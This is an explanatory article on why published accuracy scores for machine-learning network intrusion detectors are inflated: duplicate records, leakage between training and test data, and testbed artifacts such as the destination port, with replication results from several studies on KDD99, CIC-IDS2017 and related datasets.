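# Why published intrusion-detection scores are unusually high and often fail to replicate

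## How intrusion detectors are tested and what scores they report

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that watches a computer network, or a single computer, and raises an alert when activity looks like an attack. Since the late 1990s, researchers have built many such systems with machine learning. They take recorded traffic in which someone has marked the attacks, train a program on part of it, and measure how well the program picks out the attacks in the rest. They usually report scores of 97 to 99.9 percent on a handful of public datasets, but these scores often drop steeply when other researchers make the test stricter or try the detector on a different network.

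### What an IDS does

*Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, describes intrusion detection as checking the events on a computer or network for signs that someone has broken, or is about to break, its security policy. An intrusion detection system (IDS) automates that checking, and an intrusion prevention system also tries to block the attack.

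A network-based IDS reads traffic, most often at a boundary such as the link beside a firewall. A host-based IDS runs on one machine, where it can also inspect logs, running processes and file changes. Campos (2026) notes in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* that network monitoring catches attacks early but handles heavy traffic poorly. Host monitoring handles encrypted traffic and insider attacks better but adds load to the machine. Most public test data comes from networks, so most published scores are for network-based systems.

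The other main division is in how the system detects attacks. A signature-based IDS, such as the open-source programs Snort and Suricata, compares activity with rules written for known attacks. It detects those attacks accurately but misses ones that have no rule yet. An anomaly-based IDS builds a model of normal behaviour and flags departures from it. It can catch some new attacks, but it also flags harmless oddities, and any attack traffic in the data used to build the model counts as normal.

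Most of the scores quoted below come from supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled examples of both attacks and benign traffic.

### How a learned detector is trained and tested

Intrusion detectors usually classify flows, which are summary records of individual network connections. Software groups packets that have the same two addresses, two ports and protocol, then computes statistics for each group, such as duration, bytes in each direction and the gaps between packets. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) attributes the popularity of flows to encryption, privacy rules and traffic volume, all of which make it hard to inspect what packets contain. But a detector that uses only flows cannot see the packets' contents, and a harmless connection and an attack with the same sizes and timing produce the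 same flow record.

Researchers typically start by downloading a dataset whose makers have already labelled each flow as "benign" or with the name of an attack. The makers usually assign these labels by matching each flow's addresses, ports and time against their own schedule of attacks. The researchers delete unusable rows and often drop columns such as IP addresses, which would let a model memorise the attacker's machine. Most often, they then use a random split, shuffling all the records and putting 70 or 80 percent into training and the rest into testing. A frequent alternative is ten-fold cross-validation, in which they cut the shuffled data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test data.

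Next, the researchers fit a model to the training flows, often a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The model gives each test flow a score and triggers an alert if the score passes a chosen threshold. The researchers then count where the alerts agree and disagree with the labels. No stage of the test uses a live network.

This procedure treats every flow as an independent example. El Mahdaouy and colleagues point out that flows in real attack campaigns are often not independent, because the evidence of one attack is spread over many flows and sometimes over days.

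### From alerts to scores

A confusion matrix records the counts of right and wrong alerts. Suppose a test set has 10,000 flows, of which 2,000 are attacks, and a detector flags 98 percent of the attacks and 1 percent of the benign flows. *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, 2009) found several anomaly-detection methods with exactly these published rates.

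| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 attack flows | 1,960 true positives (TP) | 40 false negatives (FN) |
| 8,000 benign flows | 80 false positives (FP) | 7,920 true negatives (TN) |

All the standard scores come from these four numbers:

- Accuracy, the share of all records the detector gets right, is (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 9,880 / 10,000 = 98.8 percent.
- Detection rate, also called recall or true positive rate, is TP / (TP + FN) = 1,960 / 2,000 = 98 percent.
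- False positive rate is FP / (FP + TN) = 80 / 8,000 = 1 percent.
- Precision, the share of alerts that point to real attacks, is TP / (TP + FP) = 1,960 / 2,040 = 96.1 percent.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 3,920 / 4,040 = 97.0 percent.

Detection rate uses only the top row of the table and false positive rate only the bottom row, so neither depends on the proportion of attacks in the test set. Accuracy, precision and F1 use both rows, so they do. A program that never raised an alert would still score 80 percent accuracy on this test set, because it would be right about all 8,000 benign flows.

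Some experiments test only whether a model can tell attacks from benign activity (binary classification). Others test whether it can identify the type of attack (multiclass classification). For these, researchers calculate precision and detection rate for each type and then average them.

### The benchmark datasets

Five datasets account for a large part of the literature, and in all of them the attacks were staged.

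KDD99 is the oldest. Salvatore Stolfo and colleagues prepared it from simulated traffic that DARPA, the US defence research agency, commissioned for a 1998 evaluation. Tavallaee and colleagues count 4,898,431 records in its training file and 311,027 in its test file, each described by 41 features. The training file has 24 types of attack in four categories: denial of service, probing, break-ins from a remote machine, and ordinary users gaining administrator rights. The test file adds 14 types absent from the training file.

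NSL-KDD is a 2009 revision of KDD99 by Tavallaee's group. They deleted the repeated records, which made up most of the original, and sampled the rest so that records on which simple models disagreed carried more weight. This left 125,973 training records and 22,544 test records. The traffic is still synthetic, as the group acknowledged. The University of New Brunswick in Canada, which distributed the dataset, now lists it as unavailable.

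A laboratory at the Canberra campus of the University of New South Wales created the UNSW-NB15 dataset in 2015. According to UNSW, the commercial traffic generator IXIA PerfectStorm produced normal activity and nine types of synthetic attack, which yielded 2,540,044 records. fkie-cad, a German cyber-defence research group, describes two runs, one of 16 hours with one attack per second and one of 15 hours with ten attacks per second. The university also published a smaller official split, with 175,341 records for training and 82,332 for testing.

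The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* covers five days of traffic on a purpose-built network, from Monday 3 July to Friday 7 July 2017. Software imitated the web, file-transfer, remote-login and email habits of 25 users. Attacks began on Tuesday, each in its own time slot. Some slots were short, such as the 17 minutes for the denial-of-service tool Hulk. *Hybrid Topological Data Analysis and LSTM Networks for Enhanced Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that the dataset contains more than 2.8 million flows and 14 attack types.

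Its successor, *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS*, is a joint project of the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity and Canada's Communications Security Establishment. The institute rented machines from Amazon's cloud service to imitate an organisation with 420 computers and 30 servers, and attacked it from 50 other machines in seven scenarios that included password guessing, botnets and infiltration by email. The dataset has about 16 million records and, when the scenarios are divided by tool and method, again has 14 attack types.

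Attacks are common in all of these datasets. By Campos's counts, they make up about 13 percent of the flows in UNSW-NB15 and 20 percent of those in CIC-IDS2017. In the KDD99 training file, 80 percent of the records are attacks, so a program that flagged every record would be 80 percent accurate.

### What the literature reports

*Evaluating the efficacy of AI-driven intrusion detection systems in IoT* (Tian and Zhu, 2025) reviews 51 studies of detectors for the internet of things (networked devices such as sensors and appliances), selected from two large databases of academic papers. Its table covers accuracy, precision and F1 score, but only 36 of the 51 rows contain an accuracy figure. The others have entries such as "high", or an improvement over another method without that method's accuracy.

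Of the 36 rows, 32 have a best accuracy of 95 percent or more, and 24 have one of 99 percent or more. In 20 rows, accuracy is the only score. These counts could be off by one or two because the table lists one study twice and has two rows with identical figures. Tian and Zhu used accuracy as their main measure, saying that researchers reported it most consistently.

Campos lists similarly high scores from earlier work on the general-purpose datasets. For UNSW-NB15, More and colleagues reported accuracy above 98 percent, and Azeroual and colleagues reported 100 percent using a single decision tree and a random split. For CIC-IDS2017, Elmrabit and colleagues reported precision and recall above 99 percent for several classifiers, and four other groups reported accuracy of 99 percent or better, one of them for only some of the classes in the dataset. Farhan and Jasim came close to 99 percent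 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with a neural network designed for sequences. El Mahdaouy and colleagues cite recent deep-learning detectors at 97 percent, 98.4 percent and "nearly 100%". A figure like 97 percent is therefore shorthand for a range of reported scores, not a pooled estimate.

The choice of model makes little difference to the scores in these lists. Decision trees from the 1990s and elaborate combinations of neural networks score within a point or two of each other. Tavallaee and colleagues had found the same on KDD99. They trained seven standard learning methods three times each, and all 21 resulting models correctly labelled the same 97.97 percent of the training file and the same 86.64 percent of the separate test file. Many researchers at the time drew both their training and their test records from the training file, so almost anyone could score about 98 percent.

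Many of the lower scores come from that kind of separate test. *Hyperparameter Tuning-Based Optimized Performance Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) cites a hybrid model with 99.49 percent accuracy on NSL-KDD in validation and 88.13 percent on the test set. Validation records normally come from the same file as the training records. Across studies, accuracy on NSL-KDD ranges from 81.1 percent, in one of the studies that Tian and Zhu list, to 99.696 percent, in *A Review of Various Datasets for Machine Learning Algorithm-Based Intrusion Detection System* (2025). Differences in algorithm quality are unlikely to explain an 18-point spread on one dataset, because the algorithms differ so little elsewhere.

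Detector scores are negatively skewed in the statistical sense, meaning that most are high and a few are much lower. In Tian and Zhu's table, the median of the best accuracies is above 99 percent and the lowest is 87.3 percent. Critics of this literature sometimes call such results "positively skewed", by which they mean biased towards favourable results. Tian and Zhu did also find statistical signs that unfavourable studies are missing from print.

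### Why the high scores were surprising

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave reasons to expect worse results in their 2010 paper *Outside the Closed World*. They observed that after years of research, hardly anyone ran machine-learning anomaly detectors on real networks, and they argued that the task differs from those where machine learning does well. Learning methods are good at recognising things similar to their training examples, whereas an anomaly detector has to find things unlike them. Mistakes also do more harm than in a task like recommending books, because every false alarm takes an analyst's time and a missed attack can be a disaster. Ordinary traffic varies enormously from hour to hour, so being unusual is a poor sign that traffic is malicious, and an alert that only flags something as unusual leaves the analyst to work out what happened, a problem they called the semantic gap.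 Finally, sound testing is difficult because organisations rarely share real traffic. The point about training examples applies less to supervised classifiers, which do have attack examples to learn from. The others apply to them as well, and El Mahdaouy and colleagues still name the semantic gap among the limits of flow-by-flow detection in 2026.

One could argue that Sommer and Paxson were too pessimistic and that the field has since solved the problem. Whether the published scores support that argument depends on what counts as confirming a score.

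### Reproduction and replication

Reproduction means getting the same score from the same data and procedure, while replication means getting a similar score from new data or a sounder procedure. Reproduction can reveal typing errors, faulty code and invented results, but not a flaw in the procedure, because repeating the procedure repeats the flaw and gives the same inflated score.

Many published intrusion-detection scores are unusually high. Elmrabit and colleagues reported an F1 score of 0.997 for a random forest that separated attacks from benign flows in CIC-IDS2017. Campos also got 0.997 with the usual random 70/30 split, but his best F1 score was 0.596 when he kept all the flows of each attack campaign on one side of the split.

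## Related records in both training and test data

With the random split, Campos trained and tested his models on flows from the same attacks. This is an example of leakage, where a model receives information in training that it would not have in use. On a real network, a detector would not already have been trained on most of a new attack's flows with their correct labels.

Leakage affects security research in general. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences, on subjects from malware to network intrusion. They found leakage, which they call data snooping, at least partly present in 73 percent of the papers.

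### Exact duplicates

Programs generate most network traffic, and much of it is repetitive. A port scanner, which looks for open services on a machine, sends the same small packet to thousands of ports and mostly gets the same refusal back. Once researchers drop the address and port columns, the flow records can be identical in every remaining feature. Harmless traffic repeats too, because browsers and apps send the same requests to the same servers. Jerabek, Luxemburk and colleagues (2025), in *When Simple Model Just Works*, compared packet sizes, directions and timings in 12 public traffic datasets. In more than half of them, over 50 percent of the flows were redundant.

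After a random split, a duplicated record in the test set usually has a copy in the training set. Suppose a record occurs k times and the researcher puts 80 percent of all records into training. A copy in the test set has no match in training only if the other k − 1 copies also landed in the test set, which has a probability of about 0.2^(k−1). The chance of a match in training is therefore about 80 percent for a record that occurs twice, 96 percent for one that occurs three times, and more than 99.8 percent for one that occurs five times.

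A model can label such a test record correctly by memorizing the matching training record. To measure how well memorization alone performs, Jerabek and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour lookup, which finds the training flow most similar to each test flow and copies its label. On random splits, the lookup reached 99.8 percent accuracy on CIC-IDS2017, compared with 99.93 percent for the best published method they found. On UNSW-NB15, it reached 97.95 percent, compared with 98.85 percent. Across their 15 classification tasks, the lookup did better on datasets with more duplicates (a rank correlation of 0.74). They attribute this to copies appearing in both the training and test data, though highly automated traffic, which is both repetitive and easy to classify, could also explain some of it.

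### Near-copies from one campaign

An attack campaign is one run of an attack and can produce thousands of flows. The attack tool repeats the same request to the same target over the same link, so the flows differ by a few bytes or milliseconds. With a random split, the model is trained on most of these flows and tested on the rest.

Deleting exact duplicates still leaves related records in both training and test data, as flow counts for one version of CIC-IDS2017 show. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) starts from a corrected release of the dataset, then removes exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels. Campos counts 230,869 port-scan and infiltration flows in the corrected data without that extra cleaning. After the cleaning, only 7,695 port-scan flows and 36 infiltration flows remain, about 3 percent. But the other attack classes are the same size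 in both papers, including 95,144 flows of distributed denial of service (DDoS, a flood sent from many machines) and 6,933 flows of password guessing. Each of those flows differs from the others in at least one feature, so deduplication removes none of them, and a researcher who then shuffles the data before splitting it still puts flows from every large campaign in both the training and test sets.

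### Scaling and feature selection on the whole dataset

Leakage can also happen before researchers split the data into training and test sets. Many models need features on a common scale, so researchers often convert each value x to (x − min) / (max − min), which runs from 0 to 1. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) explains the mistake of taking the minimum and maximum from the whole dataset. If the longest flow is in the test set, its duration then affects the scaled durations in the training set. Scaling in a deployed detector could rely only on past traffic.

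Feature selection leaks more because it uses the labels. Researchers often rank features by how well they separate attack records from benign ones, then keep the best. With enough features, some will separate the test records by chance. If the ranking includes the test records, those features get into the model and raise its test score.

*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) measures these effects one at a time on eight small datasets, none of them network traffic. It compares each leaky run with a clean run that uses the same model and split. The comparison uses ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive record above a random negative one.

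| Mistake | Average change in ROC AUC, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Scaling on the whole dataset | −0.01 |
| Filling gaps with whole-dataset medians | −0.11 |
| Copying 20 percent of test records into training | +1.52 |
| Selecting features on the whole dataset | +1.93 |

Scaling on the whole dataset is still an error, but it had no measurable effect here. Duplicates added 2.55 points for random forests, which can isolate individual records, but only 0.65 for logistic regression, which fits one straight boundary. Random forests are among the most popular models in intrusion detection, so many studies use a model that gains a lot from duplicates. The size of these gains may be different on network data, where the share of duplicates is often far above 20 percent.

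In the first version of their study of firewall logs, Han and colleagues searched for the set of features that gave the highest accuracy and then reported that accuracy, measured on the same data. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) corrected this feature-selection mistake in *Optimal feature selection for firewall log analysis* by repeating the search with a separate test set. They also removed exact duplicates, which made up 12.8 percent of the records. A random forest still reached 99.90 percent accuracy without them, so duplicates could have added very little to the score. Checking for duplicates is worthwhile, but they don't always inflate scores.

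### KDD99 and NSL-KDD

KDD99 is the best-known case of duplicated data. It was built from the 1998 DARPA traffic, whose simulated attacks included two denial-of-service floods, smurf and neptune, that produced huge numbers of nearly identical connections. Tavallaee and colleagues report that Portnoy and colleagues had earlier split the data into ten parts for cross-validation and found that four consecutive parts contained only smurf records. In 2009, Tavallaee's group counted the repeated records in the training and test files.

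| File and class | Records | Distinct records | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, attacks | 3,925,650 | 262,178 | 93.32% |
| Training, normal | 972,781 | 812,814 | 16.44% |
| Test, attacks | 250,436 | 29,378 | 88.26% |
| Test, normal | 60,591 | 47,911 | 20.92% |

Duplicates made up 78.05 percent of the training file and 75.15 percent of the test file. The average attack record in the training file occurred 15 times. When researchers also took their test records from that file, most of the attacks they tested on had an exact copy that the model could have trained on.

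Repeated records also distort scores when training and test data are properly separate, because a record that occurs thousands of times in the test data counts thousands of times in the score. This can lower a model's score as well as raise it. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, got only 65.01 percent accuracy on the original test file, largely because it mislabelled one very frequent record. When that record occurred only once, the support vector machine's score rose, while the other six methods' scores fell.

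To build NSL-KDD, Tavallaee and colleagues removed duplicate records from KDD99, which left 1,074,992 for training and 77,289 for testing. They then deliberately made the data harder by dropping most of the records that all 21 of their trial models had labelled correctly. They kept 62,557 of the 1,008,297 such records in the training data and 10,694 of the 64,468 in the test data, but kept all 407 training records that at most five models had labelled correctly. When a detector scores lower on NSL-KDD than on KDD99, some of the drop therefore comes from this selection and would occur even without leakage.

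Researchers kept using KDD99 after this finding. Özgür and Erdem (2016), in *A review of KDD99 dataset usage in intrusion detection and machine learning*, found 149 journal articles from 2010 to 2015 that used it, some in its NSL-KDD form, with 14 in 2010 and 46 in 2015. Newer datasets can have the same problem. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, examined CICIoT2023, a collection of 46.8 million records of traffic from smart devices, and found that 54.8 percent of the valid records were exact repeats.

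### How copies turn 70 percent into 97

Suppose that a share d of the test attacks have a near-copy in the training data, and that the detector catches all of these. Of the remaining attacks it catches a share r. The measured detection rate is then

d + (1 − d)r.

With d = 0.9 and r = 0.7, the reported detection rate is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97, even though the detector misses 30 percent of the attacks that are new to it.

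The formula also works backwards. If the measured rate is m, then r = (m − d) / (1 − d). The same 97 percent can correspond to very different detectors:

| Share of test attacks with a near-copy in training (d) | Detection rate on the rest (r) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 80% | 85% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 95% | 40% |
| 97% | 0% |

More than 93 percent of the attack records in the KDD99 training file have an identical copy elsewhere in the file, so a random split can put copies of the same record in both training and test data. A detector that caught every duplicated record and only about 70 percent of the others would have a detection rate of about 98 percent on such a split.

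Copies of training records in the test data also hide differences between detectors. Suppose 90 percent of the test attacks are copies (d = 0.9) and two detectors catch all of them. If one detector catches 70 percent of new attacks and the other catches 40 percent, they would score 97 and 94 percent overall. The 30-point gap shrinks to three points, which may partly explain why simple and elaborate models get such similar scores on the benchmarks.

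The formula covers only the detection rate and assumes that the detector never misses a near-copy. It does not give d for a particular dataset, which depends on how similar two flows must be for a model to treat them alike. The practical way to find d is to keep related flows together, in either the training data or the test data, and test again.

### What Campos did

Campos first repeated the usual procedure, training four kinds of model with default settings on a random 70/30 split and in ten-fold cross-validation. On CIC-IDS2017, his random forest had an F1 score of 0.998 in multiclass detection, against 0.999 for Elmrabit and colleagues, and came equally close in binary detection. On UNSW-NB15 he scored higher than they had, with 0.983 against 0.912 for binary detection and 0.872 against 0.695 for multiclass. The published scores are therefore easy to reproduce with this procedure.

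He then switched to a campaign holdout, which trains without any flows from one campaign, tests on that campaign, and repeats this for each campaign. The public datasets don't mark campaign boundaries, so he approximated some campaigns by day. An attack type that ran only once can't be in both training and test data, so he merged some types. In CIC-IDS2017, five denial-of-service tools became one class with five campaigns, and password guessing against two kinds of server became one class with two campaigns. He used random forests and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The table gives his best F1 scores, with the precision and detection rate for each binary score.

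| Dataset, campaign holdout (Campos) | Binary F1 | Precision | Detection rate | Multiclass F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.596 | 0.801 | 0.474 | 0.506 |
| CIC-IDS2017, corrected | 0.949 | 0.989 | 0.912 | 0.896 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.767 | 0.870 | 0.686 | 0.288 |

On the original CIC-IDS2017, the best binary model missed more than half of the attack flows. The multiclass model detected no infiltration and correctly classified 0.5 percent of the password-guessing flows.

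The result was different on UNSW-NB15, where Campos's random forest kept a balanced accuracy of 99.3 percent for binary detection under the campaign holdout, and XGBoost had 96.9 percent. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers over the classes so that each class counts equally. When the models also had to name the type of attack, their balanced accuracy fell to 38.2 and 25.4 percent, respectively. They consistently recognised only benign traffic and one large attack class, Generic, and they labelled many other attacks as Exploits.

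The strong binary result could mean that attacks in UNSW-NB15 are easy to recognise whichever campaign they belong to, but the holdout may also be weaker for this dataset. One commercial traffic generator made all the attacks, and each of the nine attack types occurs in all four of Campos's groups. A model tested on one group has therefore been trained on the same types of attack, made by the same generator, in the other three.

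He also tried expert models, each trained to separate one type of attack from everything else. On UNSW-NB15, they raised detection rates above 95 percent for all but one attack type. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, an XGBoost expert raised the detection rate for DDoS from 0.2 to 68.4 percent, although only about half of its alerts were correct. A random-forest expert raised the rate for infiltration from 18.1 to 58.7 percent.

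Campos trained on one of the two CIC datasets and tested on the other, using only the features and labels they share. Training on 2017 and testing on 2018 gave a binary F1 of 0.776 for a random forest, 0.517 for AdaBoost (another method that combines many simple trees) and 0.381 for XGBoost. In the other direction, the best binary F1 was 0.459. The 0.776 is slightly higher than his best campaign-holdout score within the 2018 data, so for the random forest a new network was no harder than a new campaign on the same network. One multiclass result from training on 2018 and testing on 2017 had an F1 of 0.813 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.286, probably because the F1 includes benign flows, which make up most of the test set.

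### How much of the drop is leakage

Leakage may not account for the whole fall from 0.997 to 0.596, because Campos changed more than the split between those two runs. In the stricter run, he limited the trees to a depth of between three and ten levels and removed a random part of the benign flows from the training data. Some of the held-out data also came from attack tools that the model had never seen.

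Tree depth probably explains little of the best score. On CIC-IDS2017, XGBoost did best with the shallowest trees, and its F1 fell from 0.596 to 0.577 with deeper ones. The random forest's F1 rose with depth, from 0.289 to 0.519, and might have risen further without the depth limit. But on the corrected dataset and on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, both models did worse with ten levels than with three, which would be expected if deeper trees memorise the training campaigns.

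Removing benign flows from training is unlikely to be the cause either. It tends to make a model raise more alerts, which lowers precision, but the best model's main weakness was missed attacks. Its detection rate was 0.474, so even perfect precision would give an F1 of only 0.643.

The unseen tools matter more. When Campos held out one of the five denial-of-service tools, the model had to recognise it from the other four. These tools work differently. Hulk floods a web server with requests, while Slowloris keeps connections open with as little traffic as possible. Failing on one after training on the other is a real weakness in generalisation, but it means the test was harder partly because the tool was unfamiliar, not only because leaked copies were removed.

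Campos accepts this and gives several reasons for merging the classes. He aims to detect types of attack, whichever tool carries them out, and earlier studies merged the same classes. The merging affects only a few attack families in the two CIC datasets and none in UNSW-NB15. He also argues that CICFlowMeter, which computed the flow features, records only summary statistics, so the differences between tools mostly disappear. That last argument is doubtful for Hulk and Slowloris, whose connections should differ in duration and packet rate, which are both flow statistics. His broader point, that the holdout is a deliberately conservative test, is more convincing.

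The result on the corrected dataset is the strongest evidence that leakage alone does not explain the fall in F1 to 0.596. The best F1 there was 0.949, under an equally strict holdout with the same merged tools. Errors in the original data must therefore account for much of the fall, or at least make the holdout lower the score far more. Even 0.949 may slightly overstate the detector's performance, since port scans and infiltration make up 46 percent of the attack flows in the corrected data, and the scans are extremely repetitive. Campos gives no random-split score for the corrected dataset, so it is impossible to say how much the holdout lowered the score there.

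Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, measured the effect of the split more cleanly by keeping the model and features the same. They used a dataset of 3.6 million flows from smart devices, recorded in 126 capture files. They trained LightGBM, a model similar to XGBoost, first on a random split and then on a split that kept each file entirely in either the training or the test data. The random split raised the detection rate from 79.65 to 93.65 percent with one set of features, from 80.60 to 93.49 with another, and from 89.25 to 94.45 with only traffic statistics such as sizes and timings. When the features included timestamps, the choice of split made almost no difference, because the time of recording identified the attacks under either one.

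Roy and Minu's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attack and benign flows, did not show this inflation. With traffic statistics alone, macro-F1 was 92.58 percent when files stayed whole and 88.65 percent on the random split, because precision was lower on the random split (73.44 against 86.78 percent). The scores with whole files also varied by six to eight points across three repetitions, so the F1 comparison is uncertain. The experiment does support the conclusion that mixing flows from the same recording across the training and test data added between 5 and 14 points to the detection rate, except where timestamps revealed the label. This is much less than the 52 points that the detection rate lost in Campos's comparison on CIC-IDS2017, but Roy and Minu's holdout was also an easier test. Outside one attack category, a single machine launched 99.5 percent of the attack flows, so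 a model tested on a new file still faced an attacker it had seen in training.

Jerabek and colleagues found a larger effect in a related task, recognising DNS over HTTPS, which encrypts the lookups that turn website names into addresses. Their nearest-neighbour method was 98.66 percent accurate on a random split, but only 79.61 percent accurate when the training and test traffic involved different servers.

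### How to keep related records apart

The simplest precaution is to split the data before computing anything from it. Scaling limits, the medians that replace missing values and the choice of features should all be based on the training part alone. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues, 2026) computes its medians and score limits this way. Arp and colleagues recommend separating the test data during collection and storing it elsewhere until the final evaluation. Researchers who tune a model or choose its features by trial and error also need a third part of the data, for validation, to compare the attempts.

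Exact copies are easy to find. Tolay computed a hash, a short fingerprint, from all 39 features of each record in CICIoT2023. Tolay then removed every record whose hash occurred with more than one label, kept one record for each remaining hash, and used the hash to assign each record to the training, validation or test data. This left no exact overlap between the three sets. Tolay notes that other kinds of dependence may remain. Near-copies from one campaign are an obvious example.

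Some researchers defend keeping duplicates. *Data Curation and Quality Assurance for Machine Learning-based Cyber Intrusion Detection* (2021) argues that repeated records within the training data can reflect how often an attack really occurs, and that the harm comes from a large overlap between training and test data. Jerabek and colleagues add that even this overlap is acceptable if the same repetition would occur in real use, as with a scan that looks the same every week. A random split, however, creates repetition by dividing the records of a single event between training and test data, whereas a detector in use would not have already trained on part of the event.

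Data with near-copies needs to be split by group, ideally by campaign. Where the data does not record campaigns, researchers can use the capture file, the day or the host. Splitting by day fails when an attack type ran on only one day, which is why Campos had to merge classes. *Efficient Network Representation for GNN-based Intrusion Detection* (2023) notes that flows from the same user in CIC-IDS2017 are highly similar, and it splits the data by attacker and type of attack. This needs several attackers, so it would not work on Roy and Minu's data, where one machine launched nearly all the attacks. Training on earlier data and testing on later data also keeps most campaigns whole, and it includes the effect of changing traffic in the test.

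Grouping also shows how little independent evidence a benchmark contains. Campos counts about 557,000 attack flows in CIC-IDS2017 but only 14 attack campaigns, and five of the eight attack classes have just one campaign each. The data is closer to 14 independent tests than half a million, which is too few to justify reporting a detection rate to three decimal places. Campos therefore recommends that researchers publish the number of campaigns along with per-class detection rates.

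Some datasets lack the information needed to group related records. Campos wanted to use a version of the benchmarks with features standardised across datasets, but left it out because it put all flows into a single file without their time boundaries. He advises that such datasets may be unsuitable for rigorous evaluation, and that researchers should not weaken the test to fit them. Researchers who use one anyway can at least run the nearest-neighbour lookup on their split, as Jerabek and colleagues suggest. If copying the label of the most similar training flow scores nearly as high as the new detector, the benchmark gives no evidence that the detector has learned anything more.

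## Dataset artifacts that give the attacks away

Putting each campaign entirely in the training set or the test set does not help when every campaign shares the same giveaway. In the smart-device data that Roy and Minu used, a single machine launched nearly all the attacks, except those in one category. A model that sees source addresses could learn that machine's address from the training campaigns and score well on the test campaigns by recognising it, without learning anything else about attacks.

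Machine-learning researchers use the term shortcut learning for a model's reliance on features that separate attacks from benign traffic in one dataset for reasons unrelated to the attacks. Testbeds easily produce such features because their builders launch attacks from certain machines, with certain tools, at scheduled times, while other machines and scripts generate the normal traffic. Any difference between the two set-ups ends up in the flow records, even a different operating system or one more router on the path. A model trained to minimize errors will use whichever difference best separates the two classes. Test data from the same testbed contains the same differences, so the score stays high, but on another network they disappear or reverse.

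### Marks in the simulated DARPA traffic

Even the early public datasets had this problem. DARPA followed the 1998 simulation behind KDD99 with a second one in 1999, made in much the same way. Mahoney and Chan compared the 1999 traffic with real traffic from a university server in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data for Network Anomaly Detection* (2003). One of the clearest artifacts was the time to live (TTL), a packet counter that each router lowers by one so that stray packets eventually expire. TTL values of 126 and 253 occurred only in hostile traffic, whereas most background packets had 127 or 254. Each hostile value is one lower, as if the attack packets had crossed one more router. A detector could therefore catch attacks by the position of the attacker's machine in the laboratory. Unusual source addresses and TCP window sizes (how much data a machine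 is ready to receive) gave away other attacks.

The background traffic was also too regular. Real networks keep producing harmless packets with new addresses and odd header values, so a detector that flags unfamiliar values raises far more false alarms there than in the simulation. When Mahoney and Chan mixed real traffic into the simulated traffic, the five anomaly detectors they tested caught fewer attacks, but the reasons for the remaining detections were more plausible.

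KDD99 has no columns for TTL, address or window size, so these artifacts did not pass directly into it. It does have a service column, which records the type of application a connection was for and gives nearly the same information as the destination port.

### Destination port as the only feature

A port number tells the receiving machine which program a connection is for. Ports 80 and 443 are for websites, and port 22 is for SSH, a remote-login service. Most researchers drop IP addresses and source ports before training, but many keep the destination port. In *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion* (2022), D’hooge, Verkerken and colleagues measured how well the destination port alone identifies attacks. They removed duplicate records from ten datasets, deleted every column except the port and the label, and balanced the classes so that half the records were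 attacks and guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Then they trained a random forest of only ten trees.

| Dataset | Accuracy, whole dataset | Range across its parts |
|---|---|---|
| CIDDS-002 (port scans only) | 96.3% | 96.6–97.3% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 91.8% | 94.5–99.6% |
| CIC-DDoS2019 | 91.7% | 92.6–99.3% |
| NSL-KDD, random split (service column) | 90.0% | – |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 89.7% | 55.2–100% |
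| UNSW-NB15, full version | 75.7% | – |
| CIC-DoS2017 | 71.6% | – |
| CIDDS-001 | 71.2% | 70.7–89.7% |
| CTU-13 (botnets) | 70.6% | 71.1–99.2% |
| ISCX-IDS2012 | 66.3% | 57.9–100% |

D'hooge and colleagues summarise their results as 70 to 100 percent accuracy, which holds for the great majority of the models. The exceptions include parts of datasets where attack and benign flows went to the same ports, so the port did little to separate them. In the DDoS part of ISCX-IDS2012, 32,034 of the 32,183 attack flows went to port 80, which the simulated users also used for browsing, and accuracy was 57.9 percent. In the two infiltration parts of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, attack and benign flows shared the five most common ports in about equal proportions, and accuracy was 55.2 and 63.7 percent. The port separates the classes best when a scan scatters flows over many ports and the simulated users keep to a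 few.

The port can help identify an attack. Someone guessing SSH passwords has to connect to the SSH service, and a connection to a port that nobody uses is suspicious. But administrators also log in through port 22, so the port shows which service a connection targets, not whether it is hostile. How suspicious a connection to port 22 is depends on how often legitimate users log in that way, and testbed builders set that frequency when they write the scripts. In the password-guessing part of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the port distinguished attacks from normal traffic with 100 percent accuracy, which could not happen on a network whose staff use SSH every day. The evidence of a scan is that one machine contacts many ports, which cannot be seen in any single flow.

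D'hooge and colleagues describe the result as a paradox for dataset makers and recommend leaving the port column out. If attack and benign traffic have the same mix of ports, the column is useless, and if they don't, it is a shortcut. The advice is convincing for benchmarks but less clearly right for an organisation that trains a detector on its own traffic, where the proportions on each port are real, although they can still change.

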